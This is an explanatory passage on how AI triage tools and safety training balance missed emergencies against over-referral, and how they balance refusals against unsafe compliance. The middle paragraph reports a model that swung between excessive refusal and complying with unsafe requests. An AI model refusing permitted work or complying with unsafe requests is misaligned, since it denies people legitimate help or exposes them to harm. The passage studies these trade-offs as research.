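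In emergency triage, avoiding omissions means sending more people to urgent care. *CRS-Triage* (2026) reports that raising the penalty for underestimating urgency consistently reduced that error but made overestimates more common. The penalty chosen for underestimates was three times as large as the one for overestimates. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found a similar trade-off without any change in training, as chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to overestimate urgency more. Of their 786 errors, 763 were overestimates, so these chatbots did not show a general preference for doing nothing.

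Penalizing refusals can also lead to unsafe answers. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) describes training a model that can ask clarifying questions about images and text. The training penalized a refusal only when the request was harmless, but when this penalty had about the same weight as the reward for safety, the model swung between refusing too much and complying with unsafe requests. The developers then gave safety a much larger weight. They also found that rewarding short conversations, as earlier systems did, discouraged the model from asking questions when a request was risky.

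Developers can sometimes change how a model weighs missed emergencies against unnecessary referrals without retraining it. If missing an emergency is five times as bad as an unnecessary referral, referring the patient is the better choice once the probability of an emergency exceeds 1/6, or about 17%. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) used this ratio to study triage by language models. In one set of cases, GPT-5-mini identified only 42% of emergencies while referring 8% of the other patients, which suggests that it put too much weight on avoiding unnecessary referrals. The paper attributes much of the unsafe behaviour of a deployed triage tool to the lack of a stated priority between the two errors. When the researchers stated the priority in plain language, capable models shifted their decisions towards it.
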